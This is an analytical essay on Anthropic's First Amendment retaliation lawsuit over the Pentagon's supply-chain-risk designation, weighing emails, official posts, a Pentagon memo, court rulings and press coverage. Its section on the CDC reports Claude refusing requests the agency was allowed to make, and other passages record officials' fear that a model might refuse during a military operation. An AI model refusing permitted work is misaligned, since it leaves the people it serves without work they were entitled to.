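A Pentagon official gave Albergotti a better argument: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is a fair objection even if Anthropic would always have said yes, because a commander needs to know in advance what he may do. The contract could have exempted missile defense, but any list of exemptions will leave out some emergencies that nobody foresaw. But the limits were only contractual, so a commander who ignored them during an attack would have faced a contract dispute afterwards.

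### Publicity during the talks

Michael complained that Anthropic was "leveraging" good-faith negotiations for its own public relations. Amodei had published his refusal while the two men were still discussing a draft. Many negotiators would sympathise with Michael, because once one side makes its position public, both sides find it harder to give way without embarrassment.

In a retaliation case, however, this complaint is the most damaging part of the memo, because Michael named speech as one of the reasons for the designation. Harlow answered that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent, and that Anthropic's statements about the Pentagon helped show whether it saw itself as a partner or an adversary. The general principle is sound, since the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment does not prevent using a person's words to prove motive. But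 the words have to be relevant to the intent in question. A published objection to autonomous weapons is good evidence that Anthropic would turn down a contract, but very weak evidence that it would secretly damage a military system.

Harlow also cited an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leadership, apparently Amodei's 27 February memo telling staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater". The news article that published the memo was dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had known of the message before then, so it can hardly have been one of their reasons for the designation.

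His point about Amodei's earlier statements was stronger. The Pentagon already knew Amodei's views on AI safety and kept working with Anthropic, so those views alone cannot explain what happened in February. But the Pentagon had known about the two limits for just as long. The new developments were Anthropic's refusal to give them up and the public argument about it. The government maintains that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently.

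### The question about a live operation

In a 17 March declaration, Michael said the Anthropic executive who spoke to the software vendor had questioned the "propriety" of using Claude in a military operation. Harlow told Judge Lin that the details were not suitable for the public record.

She asked whether the executive might just have wanted to know if using Claude there was a good idea. Harlow said the record ruled that out. He added that the question had also worried the prime contractor, and that a supplier's executives had no business asking how and why the military was using their product. He feared that the question reflected a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model. Parloff also recorded Mongan's reply that one executive had asked a third party one question, and that nobody had tried to interfere with the operation.

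In her ruling, Judge Lin did not accept that the record settled what the executive had meant, and she treated Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection as undisputed. Harlow's view that suppliers should not ask where their products are used is hard to accept. A manufacturer has ordinary reasons to want to know, particularly if it considers its product unreliable for some purposes.

Press reports describe what may be the same episode, though Judge Lin's ruling does not name the operation it discusses. According to these reports, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defense software company, about Claude's role in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern.

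Michael described the Venezuelan episode on a podcast on 6 March. He said he had wondered what would happen "if this software went down" or refused a request in the next such fight, and had raised this with Hegseth. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department's leaders then realised how dependent they were on a single supplier. Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before then.

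This is the best evidence for the Pentagon's reading outside the court record. Michael describes a fear unrelated to Amodei's criticism and says he reported it to the man who made the decision, which the emails to Amodei could not show. The evidence is weaker because Michael was speaking after the designation, and a day after Anthropic announced that it would sue. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* on 5 March that the company saw "no choice" but to go to court.

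The timing of the episode also fits poorly with the memo. If Michael meant the raid in Venezuela, the question about it came before the "final weeks" in which he said Anthropic turned to the press, yet he listed it last, as the event that made an already hostile posture worse. He responded sensibly to the fear by approaching OpenAI and other developers, and he wanted them all on the same terms "because I need redundancy". Relying on one supplier is a good reason to find a second, but it does not explain why Anthropic should be barred from the market.

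### The refused prompts at the CDC

The government's lawyers also relied on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Michael did not include the episode among the four reasons in his summary of the growing risk. He raised it in his two declarations in March, after Anthropic had sued. Harlow brought it up late in the hearing, saying he had forgotten it earlier.

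Still, it is the government's only concrete example of Claude failing to do what a federal agency was allowed to ask of it. A contract that permits a request is of little use if the model has learned to refuse it. Harlow said the Pentagon feared the same failure in a situation where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake.

Anthropic replied that it had built Claude Gov to avoid this problem with the commercial model, and had worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no indication that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The head of Anthropic's public sector business said that, apart from the argument over the limits, government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

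The CDC incident supports a narrower worry than Harlow's, which is that even a separate government model could refuse something it should not, since Claude Gov also contains trained behavior. But any developer's model may have this defect, and testing can find it. The incident gives little evidence about whether Anthropic could be trusted, except that the company corrected the fault when it learned of it.

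### The trust email

If officials had been losing confidence in Anthropic over the winter, the emails might show it. In its reply brief, the government cited one email as evidence that Michael's trust in Anthropic was already in question. In that email, Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. It is on page 7 of the record, and its exact date is unclear.

Judge Lin called this a "single, elliptical reference" and read it instead as Michael asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses.

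Her reading fits the words better. The principle was the Pentagon's own, and Anthropic was the party that doubted it. "The threat environment" most naturally refers to the country's enemies, so the sentence would be an ordinary appeal for a supplier to be flexible in dangerous times. One could argue on Michael's behalf that trust goes both ways and that people ask for it when a relationship is already in difficulty. That would show that the talks were strained, which nobody doubts, but not that he thought Anthropic was dangerous.

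Better evidence of distrust comes from the week of the ultimatum. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, said then that the Pentagon "does not trust that Anthropic will be a reliable vendor", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He was an outside observer with no part in the lawsuit, so he had not invented this argument for court. But the quarrel was already public by then, and he described the Pentagon's concern as an unreliable vendor, which is a much smaller problem than a hostile one.

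The government's lawyers also used the correspondence to argue that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the designation had really been about speech. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since an official bent on punishing a critic might be expected to break off contact. But the continued negotiations are hard to reconcile with the claim of lost trust, because an official who believed that a supplier had become a threat to national security would have had even more reason to stop.

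### Is bargaining protected speech?

The government's lawyers also made an argument that would have defeated the retaliation claim whatever the government's motive. They wrote in June that Anthropic had refused a contract term, which is commercial conduct, and so "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue".

The concern behind this is sensible. Every company that negotiates with the government says things in the process, and many don't get the contract. If refusing to agree on terms counted as protected speech, any supplier that lost a contract could claim the government had violated its constitutional rights.

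Judge Lin relied on two Supreme Court decisions to reject the argument. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, a 2018 case about fees for public-sector unions, the court held that what a union says when bargaining with a government can concern matters of great public importance, such as state spending. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 case about a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group, the court refused to treat the dispute as merely about business dealings. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Pentagon, "privately and publicly", what its red lines were and gave its practical and moral reasons.

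On this view, the emails themselves are protected speech, even though they were private. In *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a teacher kept her First Amendment protection when she complained to her principal in private. Judge Lin did not need to treat the refusal of a term as speech too, though Amodei's email of 15 January both held to the limits and explained them.

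The status of the emails made little difference to the result. Amodei's public statements were enough to satisfy the first element of the retaliation test, and Judge Lin found that the public quarrel had provoked the punishment. The government's argument would have been much stronger if Anthropic had objected only in the emails and officials had responded only by ending the contract.

### The Pickering argument

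The government argued that if speech was involved, the court should use the more lenient *Pickering* test. The Supreme Court extended that test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a case about a Kansas trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticising the commissioners. Harlow said the Pentagon had likewise acted as a customer dealing with a supplier.

Judge Lin tested this with hypothetical cases at the hearing. In one, the government ended the defense contracts of everyone who had criticised the president, saying it could no longer trust them. Harlow said *Pickering* would still apply and the outcome would depend on the facts the government could present. He would not say outright that ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. But he conceded that *Pickering* does not cover government action beyond keeping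 or ending contracts.

This concession was damaging because Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic went further than that. Judge Lin held that they used the government's sovereign power, which it has over everyone, rather than its power as a customer. She also thought the announcements were meant to make a public example of Anthropic, a tactic that works by frightening other companies.

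Harlow's best hope was for the court to consider the formal designation separately, because it excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems, which is much closer to an ordinary purchasing decision than the other measures were. Judge Lin wrote that the government had conceded that she should view all the measures together. Parloff's paraphrase suggests that Harlow resisted more, objecting that the president and Hegseth had different powers and that the defendants were "not a monolith".

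Judge Lin applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. The government said the dispute was about a single contract, and that airing it in public did not make it a matter of public concern. She replied that Anthropic was discussing the limits on how a government may use advanced AI. To weigh against Anthropic's speech, the government cited its loss of trust, which it based on Anthropic's questions, the two limits, the CDC episode and the operation. It also cited the danger that Anthropic might interfere with military systems. She found that the measures went far beyond what this danger could justify, reaching agencies with no role in national security.

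One recent precedent supported the government's position. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Lin's court, refused in 2026 to find retaliation in an executive order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Judge Lin found that case different because the order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security.

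Other judges were more reluctant to question the Pentagon's judgment. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Even in California, Mongan accepted for Anthropic that the *Pickering* test might govern an ordinary procurement decision, such as buying from someone else.

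## Anthropic's reading: punishment for public criticism

Anthropic argues that the Pentagon could have responded to a refused contract term in the ordinary way, by no longer buying Claude, but that officials went much further because the company had criticised them. Its lawyers made this argument in the California complaint on 9 March, in the D.C. Circuit brief on 22 April and in the California motion for summary judgment on 10 June. In the motion they called the administration "remarkably transparent" about its "campaign of retaliation", as Lyskawa reported in *Anthropic Says Feds' Retaliation Efforts Are Evident* (2026). Anthropic says it can quote the motive from what officials published, whereas most plaintiffs in retaliation cases have to infer it.

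### A broad claim and a narrow one

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) presents a broad theory, alleging that officials told the company to abandon its views on AI safety or suffer for them, then carried out the threat when Anthropic "adhered to its longstanding views".

In its appeal brief, Anthropic likewise attributed the designation to its "public statements and positions in contract negotiations". It had fallback arguments in case the judges regarded bargaining as conduct rather than speech. One was that Anthropic meant its refusal to convey a message and officials understood it that way. The First Amendment can protect such conduct, as the Supreme Court held of flag burning in *Texas v. Johnson*. Another argument was that trying to persuade Hegseth was petitioning the government, which the First Amendment also protects.

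The narrower claim is that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Judge Lin ruled mainly on this ground and left the petition theory undecided. The narrower claim is better because the broad one makes it very hard to distinguish punishing an opinion from rejecting a contract term. But the narrower claim also needs more evidence, since Anthropic has to show that the publicity itself angered officials.

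### Polite emails and public insults

The emails help Anthropic because they are very different from what officials said about the company in public. Michael never told Amodei in the emails that the company was a security risk. Amodei explained the limits largely by how the models behave, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The complaint collects examples of the officials' public statements.

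On 16 February, Axios quoted a Pentagon source who promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". A week later, it quoted an official saying the problem with Amodei was that "with him, it's ideological". Anthropic also told the court that the department had called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex". Those words probably come from a post Michael published on X on 26 February, the same day Amodei emailed him about the Pentagon's last draft. If so, Michael's courtesy in the emails is poor evidence of what he thought of Amodei by then.

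Trump told Politico on 5 March that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that". Anthropic takes "that" to mean expressing its views, but Trump could equally have meant refusing the Pentagon's terms. "Forcing our hand" is also ambiguous, and fits a grievance about bargaining better than one about public criticism. The complaint itself cites an official who blamed Anthropic's "behavior" in the negotiations, which is close to what the government's lawyers later argued.

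The remark about ideology is more useful to Anthropic because it concerns what Amodei believed. Two other Pentagon officials also described Hegseth's order as ideological, speaking to the news site Defense One in early March. One managed information security and the other assessed supply chain risks, so they knew the subject. But both were anonymous, and neither is known to have taken part in the decision.

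### The wording of the two posts

The posts of 27 February are better evidence of motive than the emails, because they came from the two men who made the decisions. The posts also imposed the measures Anthropic was challenging. Anthropic compared them with Trump's executive order against the law firm Jenner & Block, where a federal judge in Washington found that the order's text left no question about the causal link. *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute on 24 March, had suggested that the posts might strengthen the lawsuit.

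Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", "Silicon Valley ideology" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He said it had cloaked itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. He wrote that its stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and promised a "more patriotic" replacement.

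Insults prove little by themselves, and some of these words are ambiguous. "Arrogance" could describe how Amodei behaved in a meeting. In the same sentence, Hegseth called the week a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the government, which sounds like a customer's complaint. "Rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" are much harder to read as complaints about business conduct. Rhetoric is speech and virtue-signaling requires an audience, and Amodei had published his refusal the day before.

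The complaint about "ideology" supports Anthropic's reading in a less obvious way. Amodei made an engineering case for the limits in the emails and a more political one in his January essay. An official who knew only the emails would have had less reason to complain of ideology than one who had read the essay or the interview. This is suggestive at best, because Amodei also expressed a political opinion in the emails when he argued that surveillance law was out of date.

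Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "duplicity". He did not say what the deceit was, but Michael used the word "duplicitous" in his memo a few days later and complained that Anthropic had gone to the press during private talks. Hegseth may well have had the same grievance, in which case his accusation of bad faith was at least partly about Anthropic speaking in public.

Both posts also contain the Pentagon's explanation. Trump wrote that Anthropic wanted to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth wrote that it wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. These complaints about the contract matter most to the government's defense that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public criticism.

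### What "strong-arm" meant

Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this to mean that the company had applied public pressure, for two reasons. The phrase appeared among repeated references to rhetoric and ideology, and the private talks had been "staid and respectful", and Anthropic had offered to leave in an orderly way. If nobody had used strong-arm tactics in private, the accusation must have been about what Anthropic did in public.

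The tone of the emails matters most at this point in her ruling, but the inference is weaker than she suggests. Trump said in the same sentence that the strong-arming was meant to force the Pentagon to obey Anthropic's terms, and Hegseth wrote that the company wanted the military's "submission". Read alone, either statement could describe hard bargaining. A supplier can bargain hard in very polite emails, especially when the customer depends on its product as heavily as the Pentagon did on Claude.

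Amodei's offer to leave is better evidence than the tone of the emails that Anthropic wasn't strong-arming the Pentagon. Strong-arming requires some kind of threat, and the natural threat for a supplier in Anthropic's position would have been to cut the Pentagon off, which Amodei promised not to do.

A further difficulty is that motive depends on what Trump and Hegseth thought the talks were like, and there is no sign that either had read the emails. Hegseth had met Amodei once that week and otherwise presumably relied on Michael, who wrote on 2 March of Anthropic's "hostility in negotiations". If Michael had told Hegseth the same thing in February, Hegseth could sincerely have believed that Anthropic was bullying the department in private, however courteous the emails were.

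Judge Lin was also deciding the case without a trial, so she had to draw reasonable inferences in favor of the side opposing the motion, which here was the government. She wrote that the phrase was "best read" as a reference to public pressure, but choosing among plausible readings is normally left for trial. An appeals court could fault her for making that choice.

The finding on motive would probably hold without the phrase, since "rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" support it independently. The two readings also overlap. A company that goes to the newspapers to improve its contract terms is both bargaining and speaking, and an official who punishes it for going to the newspapers is still punishing speech.

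### The Michael memo as an admission

Anthropic's lawyers could also use the complaints about publicity in the Michael memo much like an admission, a damaging statement by the other side.

Anthropic listed the relevant passages for the D.C. Circuit. Michael faulted the company for its public "spat" with the department, the public statements of "Anthropic's CEO and others", and what he saw as "brand-building" and "marketing". In his later declarations he also brought up its discussions with the press. Judge Lin called the memo's references to Anthropic's public stance "direct evidence" that speech was a substantial motivating factor.

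The memo helps Anthropic in two ways. Michael wrote it for colleagues as a formal analysis, so the government can't dismiss his words as political theatre. It also connects the speech to the designation, whereas Hegseth's letter to Anthropic only repeats the statutory formula and doesn't show why he acted.

Judge Lin overstated the point slightly, however, when she wrote that the memo traced the rise in risk "principally" to publicity. Michael gave three other reasons and did not rank the four. The legal test does not require publicity to be the principal reason, so her conclusion still stands. The memo also came after the posts, so it is evidence about the formal designation of 3 March, and only indirectly about what Trump and Hegseth were thinking on 27 February.

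### The size of the punishment

Anthropic also argued that the punishment was too severe to be a response to a contract dispute. According to its brief, procurement officials can normally end a contract for the government's convenience, have a subcontractor removed, or decline to award new work. In extreme cases, they can bar a company from federal contracts after giving it notice and a chance to respond. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had publicly used the 2018 supply chain act only once before, against a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised.

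Judge Lin was also struck that officials announced the punishment on social media before they had begun the formal process of making findings. This supported her view that they wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The severity of the designation is good evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they were punishing it for public criticism. Hegseth had threatened the designation to get the contract term he wanted, and a negotiator may carry out a threat simply so that the next supplier believes him. In that case, he would be making an example of Anthropic for refusing, whether or not it had criticised anyone. The severity therefore supports Anthropic's reading mainly in combination with the words of the posts and the memo.

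### The outside briefs

Many organisations and individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court their views. In the D.C. Circuit, they included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic moral theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also took part in a personal capacity, although both companies compete with Anthropic for government work. By 22 April nobody had filed in support of the Pentagon.

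In California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) made the fullest argument about speech. It filed jointly with the online civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress and an association of First Amendment lawyers. On retaliation, the groups relied on the Hegseth post and the Michael memo, and argued that the Pentagon had in effect admitted its motive.

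Their more original argument was that Claude's design is protected expression. People at Anthropic decided what Claude should say and refuse, much as an editor decides what to print, so a demand to remove safeguards was a demand to change the company's speech. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had summarised the same argument for Cato when the group filed its first brief in March. If the argument is right, refusing a term is protected just as criticising the Pentagon is, and the legal distinction between them largely disappears.

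The argument fits the facts poorly. The two limits were only contract terms, so accepting all lawful uses would not by itself have changed anything Claude said. FIRE and its partners answered this in part by treating the usage policy as a further statement of Anthropic's values. But the more a model expresses its maker's values, the easier it is for the Pentagon to say it fears having those values in a weapons system. Judge Lin's ruling avoided this problem because it was based on what Anthropic said about the limits.

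Other briefs described the effects of the punishment. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned that it would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks among those who understand it best. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and reported that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) announced a brief by the spending watchdog's foundation opposing what it called a government-wide boycott. Judge Lin cited the AI workers and the trade associations in considering whether the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

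All of these California briefs reached the court by 17 June, about two weeks before the emails came out. They relied on the posts, the memo and press reports, so their agreement with Anthropic was not based on the emails. Judge Lin had already concluded in March that Hegseth "expressly tied Anthropic's punishment to its attitude and rhetoric in the press", and the emails gave her a further reason to think so.

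### The government employees case

The government's best precedent was the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). In March 2025 Trump removed collective bargaining rights from workers at many federal agencies, citing national security. In a fact sheet published with the order, the White House complained that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". Six unions sued for retaliation, and a trial judge blocked the order.

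The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It assumed that the unions had made an initial case of retaliation, but held that Trump would have issued the order anyway. The order contained nothing hostile, and most of the fact sheet was about security. The judges declined to read the fact sheet's hostile lines "in the worst possible light", particularly when a president was using a security power that Congress had given him.

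Judge Lin distinguished the case mostly because the challenged actions themselves contained the hostile language about Anthropic, and their main purpose seemed to her to be retaliation.

Her distinction is convincing for the two posts. Trump and Hegseth put the insults and the orders in the same text, so nobody has to look for the motive in a separate document. The formal designation is closer to the union case, because Hegseth's letter was neutral and the hostile remarks were in a supporting paper. But unlike the fact sheet, the Michael memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and its reasons included the complaints about the press.

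The union case also weakens Anthropic's argument from severity. The Ninth Circuit refused to infer a bad motive when the unions pointed out that the order covered agencies with no real security role. Judge Lin gave weight to a similar fact, that Trump's ban reached agencies with nothing to do with national security. The difference is that Congress had let the president decide which agencies to exclude from bargaining, whereas the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

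One of the Ninth Circuit judges, John Owens, added a caution that helps Anthropic. He noted that the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and that a fully developed record might lead to a different result. Judge Lin's August ruling came after the government had filed its record.

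## How reporters read the emails

Most reporters who covered the emails in July 2026 presented them as an argument over whether the Pentagon or Anthropic decides how the military uses AI. That is a fair description, but it does not settle the lawsuit. Anthropic has to prove that officials punished it for what it said, and a dispute over control does not by itself show that.

### The July coverage

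The Wall Street Journal's selection began with Michael's email of 14 January, in which he tried to restart the talks after the holidays. Ramkumar and colleagues wrote that the messages documented how the relationship "initially soured". The reporters traced the dispute to Anthropic's opposition to domestic surveillance and AI-powered weapons, and to the Pentagon's desire to make its own national security decisions. Their introduction mentioned the designation as a later event and did not raise retaliation. "Initially" was accurate, because the emails are a much better source for how the quarrel began than for the week in which Trump and Hegseth ended it.

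Dellinger quoted harsher messages in Gizmodo, including "just not workable" and the offer of "one more chance". The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) used much the same passages a day later and stated the common reading most plainly, that the fight was about "who decides how the US military uses frontier AI".

The Next Web reported that Anthropic was alleging retaliation and that a judge had agreed in March, but it did not examine whether the emails strengthened that claim. It also noted that Michael had held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, as The Guardian and ProPublica had reported. A financial motive would be a third explanation for the designation. It would make the security rationale a pretext without proving that anyone was punishing speech. Nothing published from the emails is evidence for or against such a motive.

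On 19 July Internal Tech Emails published the opening of Amodei's 15 February message under the neutral heading "Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon".

The view that the dispute was about control predated the emails' release, so reporters in July could fit the new documents into a story they already knew. In February, Albergotti had pointed readers to a Lawfare argument that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO".

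### Mistakes in the coverage

The Next Web also wrote that an appeals court had reversed Judge Lin's injunction in April, but no court did. The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation, under section 4713. The government appealed Judge Lin's order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The mistake could lead readers to think that a higher court had already rejected the retaliation finding when the emails came out.

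Michael's "very close" email of 4 March was public before the July revelations. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were “very close”* (2026) described it on 23 March. The email supports an even earlier report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026), published on 5 March. Michael posted the same day that there was "no active" negotiation, according to a later Axios report, and this could have been true by then.

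Another common error was to describe the two limits as part of the model. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that Anthropic imposed them through both its contract and safeguards built into Claude. In the version the Pentagon used, they existed only in the contract. The confusion is understandable, since "guardrails" can mean either. But it favors the Pentagon, because a supplier sounds much more dangerous if it has programmed its objections into military software than if it has written them into a contract.

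### A dispute about terms fits both cases

The government can accept the reporters' reading of the emails in full, because if Michael and Amodei fell out over who sets the limits, the Pentagon was responding to a refusal.

Anthropic can accept this reading too. It says the disagreement over terms was real but civil and months old, and that the government punished the company only once the dispute became public. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the emails the same way. She saw "two separate courses of action" inside the government. Michael was negotiating by email with apparent optimism. Meanwhile, amid heavy press coverage, Hegseth threatened the company, and then he and Trump punished it. She concluded that officials objected to Anthropic's public speech, not its private bargaining position.

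Another possible explanation for the two tracks is that Hegseth was applying pressure so that Michael could get the clause. That pressure would not be punishment for speech. The emails fit both explanations, so Judge Lin needed the posts, the memo and the dates of the news coverage to choose between them.

The lawyers don't seem to have treated the emails as decisive either. In Parloff's long account of the 30 July hearing, held four weeks after the emails' release, the two sides argue mainly about the Michael memo and the limits of *Pickering*, and hardly mention the emails.

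Descriptions of Anthropic's own case sometimes blur the same distinction. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned in October that the panel's decision exposed American firms to punishment "for refusing Pentagon demands". That is a serious complaint about the reach of section 4713, but it concedes too much as a summary of the First Amendment claim, because the government also says it was responding to the refusal.

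### What unnamed sources said in February

The emails confirm much of the reporting from before the break. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), a person familiar with the matter named the same two sticking points that Amodei had raised in December. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) appeared on 15 February, eleven days after Michael made that threat in writing.

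Scientific American recounted that a senior official also told Axios it was "unworkable" for the Pentagon to negotiate around the gray areas in Anthropic's limits. This is very close to Michael's private wording. The official may have been Michael or someone repeating the department's line. Either way, an official was telling a reporter the substance of private talks in the same month that Michael, by his later account, was losing patience with Anthropic for doing the same. The official also described the state of negotiations with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

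A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say. The emails broadly support this account. They are harder to reconcile with a Pentagon official's remark to Albergotti that the dispute "has nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". Amodei raised both subjects in his first message and was still defending the limits on them in late February. The official may have meant only that the Pentagon had no such plans and disliked having to ask for exceptions, but the published emails do not show whether that was true.

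The emails neither confirm nor contradict the news report most relevant to retaliation. On 24 February Axios wrote that the Pentagon "wants to punish Anthropic", and quoted an official as saying, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them". That need would explain Michael's courtesy and the continued drafting. The government therefore cannot easily use the continued talks to show that nobody resented Anthropic's speech, and Anthropic cannot infer much goodwill from polite emails. Axios tied the wish to punish to the feud over safeguards, which could again mean the refusal or the publicity.

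### The Atlantic's account of the last day

The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* gives the fullest anonymous account of the final breakdown. According to a source familiar with the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to promise not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but had qualified the promises with phrases such as "as appropriate". On the morning of Friday 27 February, Anthropic heard that Hegseth's team would make a major concession by dropping those phrases. That afternoon it learned that the Pentagon still wanted Claude to analyze bulk data collected from Americans. The data could include their chatbot questions, search histories, movements and card transactions, all cross-referenced. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed.

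The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* combined this account with reporting by the New York Times. In that version, Michael pressed for permission to process commercially available data, including location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act if it got a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, but the Pentagon declined.

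The emails support the earlier part of this story. Phrases like "as appropriate" would explain Amodei's 26 February complaint about the Pentagon's draft. He had also objected to lawful domestic surveillance before then, so he did not invent the issue on the last afternoon. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic did not rule out autonomous weapons forever and offered to help make them more reliable, which fits the engineering argument in the emails.

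The published emails don't cover Friday's talks, at least some of which took place by telephone. Accounts of the concession, the intelligence offer and the final demand therefore still rely on unnamed sources. So do accounts of a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic reportedly rejected that proposal because a model in a distant data center can still make decisions for a networked drone.

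According to the New York Times, Trump told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had already prepared his post about Anthropic. This is better evidence of motive than the bulk data. If that is right, the afternoon's disagreement cannot have been his reason for writing the post, though a deal might have stopped him from publishing it. The obvious prompt is Amodei's public statement the day before, which was both a refusal and a criticism.

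### Michael's answer

Michael did not deny that the Pentagon wanted such data. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) on 5 March, he said that Anthropic buys databases and scrapes the internet "at mass scale", and asked why his department could not. He rejected the word surveillance, saying that watching Americans was not the Pentagon's business. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes his complaint on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people". It also reports that he told Bloomberg in February about assurances given "in writing". Michael and The Atlantic's source thus largely agree about what the Pentagon wanted but differ over what to call it. Their accounts of the contract would also be compatible if the written assurances had escape clauses.

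The emails support some of Michael's other claims less well. He called surveillance and autonomous weapons "red herrings" that Anthropic had leaked because they sounded frightening, but Amodei had raised both on 4 December, weeks before the press coverage began. Michael also said he had inherited 25 pages of restrictions, including one on planning strikes, and he had good reason to object to that. But Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, which more simply explains why the press heard mainly about the two that remained.

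His complaint about leaks is more useful to Anthropic than anything reporters quoted from the emails in July, because he wrote the risk assessment and was expressing anger at Anthropic's publicity two days after the designation. He said the company was trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over "the consumer who's anti-Trump", and concluded that "this was an info op". He could still say that he objected to the leaking of private talks and not to the opinions. He also named a different "trigger point", the question about Claude's use in the Maduro raid, but the published emails give no information about that.

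By August his account matched the documents even less. He told the Ruthless podcast that on the Thursday before the deadline Anthropic announced it was "pulling out" and called Trump a dictator. That Thursday Amodei was sending objections to a draft, and the following Wednesday Michael thanked him for a new draft. The dictator remark may be a confused memory of the angry memo Amodei sent his staff after the punishment.

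### Readers who took the Pentagon's side

That podcast persuaded CDR Salamander (2026), a military blogger who had served at the allied headquarters in Kabul. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, he compared Anthropic's limits to the "national caveats" that some governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers, of whom only 100 could join a combat mission, and part of his job was to plan around this. He thought the Pentagon's decision was "unavoidable".

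His comparison was a good argument for demanding that all lawful uses be allowed, but he did not explain why it would also justify calling Anthropic a security risk. He complained that firsthand accounts were scarce, although the emails had been public for two months.

Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, offered an explanation that would also help the government defend against the speech claim. The Decoder reports that she thought accepting Anthropic's terms would have set a precedent for later negotiations, and that the Pentagon forced the confrontation partly to show strength. She noted that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing American law, which makes military need a weaker explanation for the Pentagon's resistance.

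It is hard to find independent lawyers who think the emails help the government. Outside briefs filed before the March hearing "overwhelmingly" supported Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press, but the people who wrote them had not seen the record. The Justice Department itself has argued that the emails support the government's case, citing the message about trust and the continued talks.

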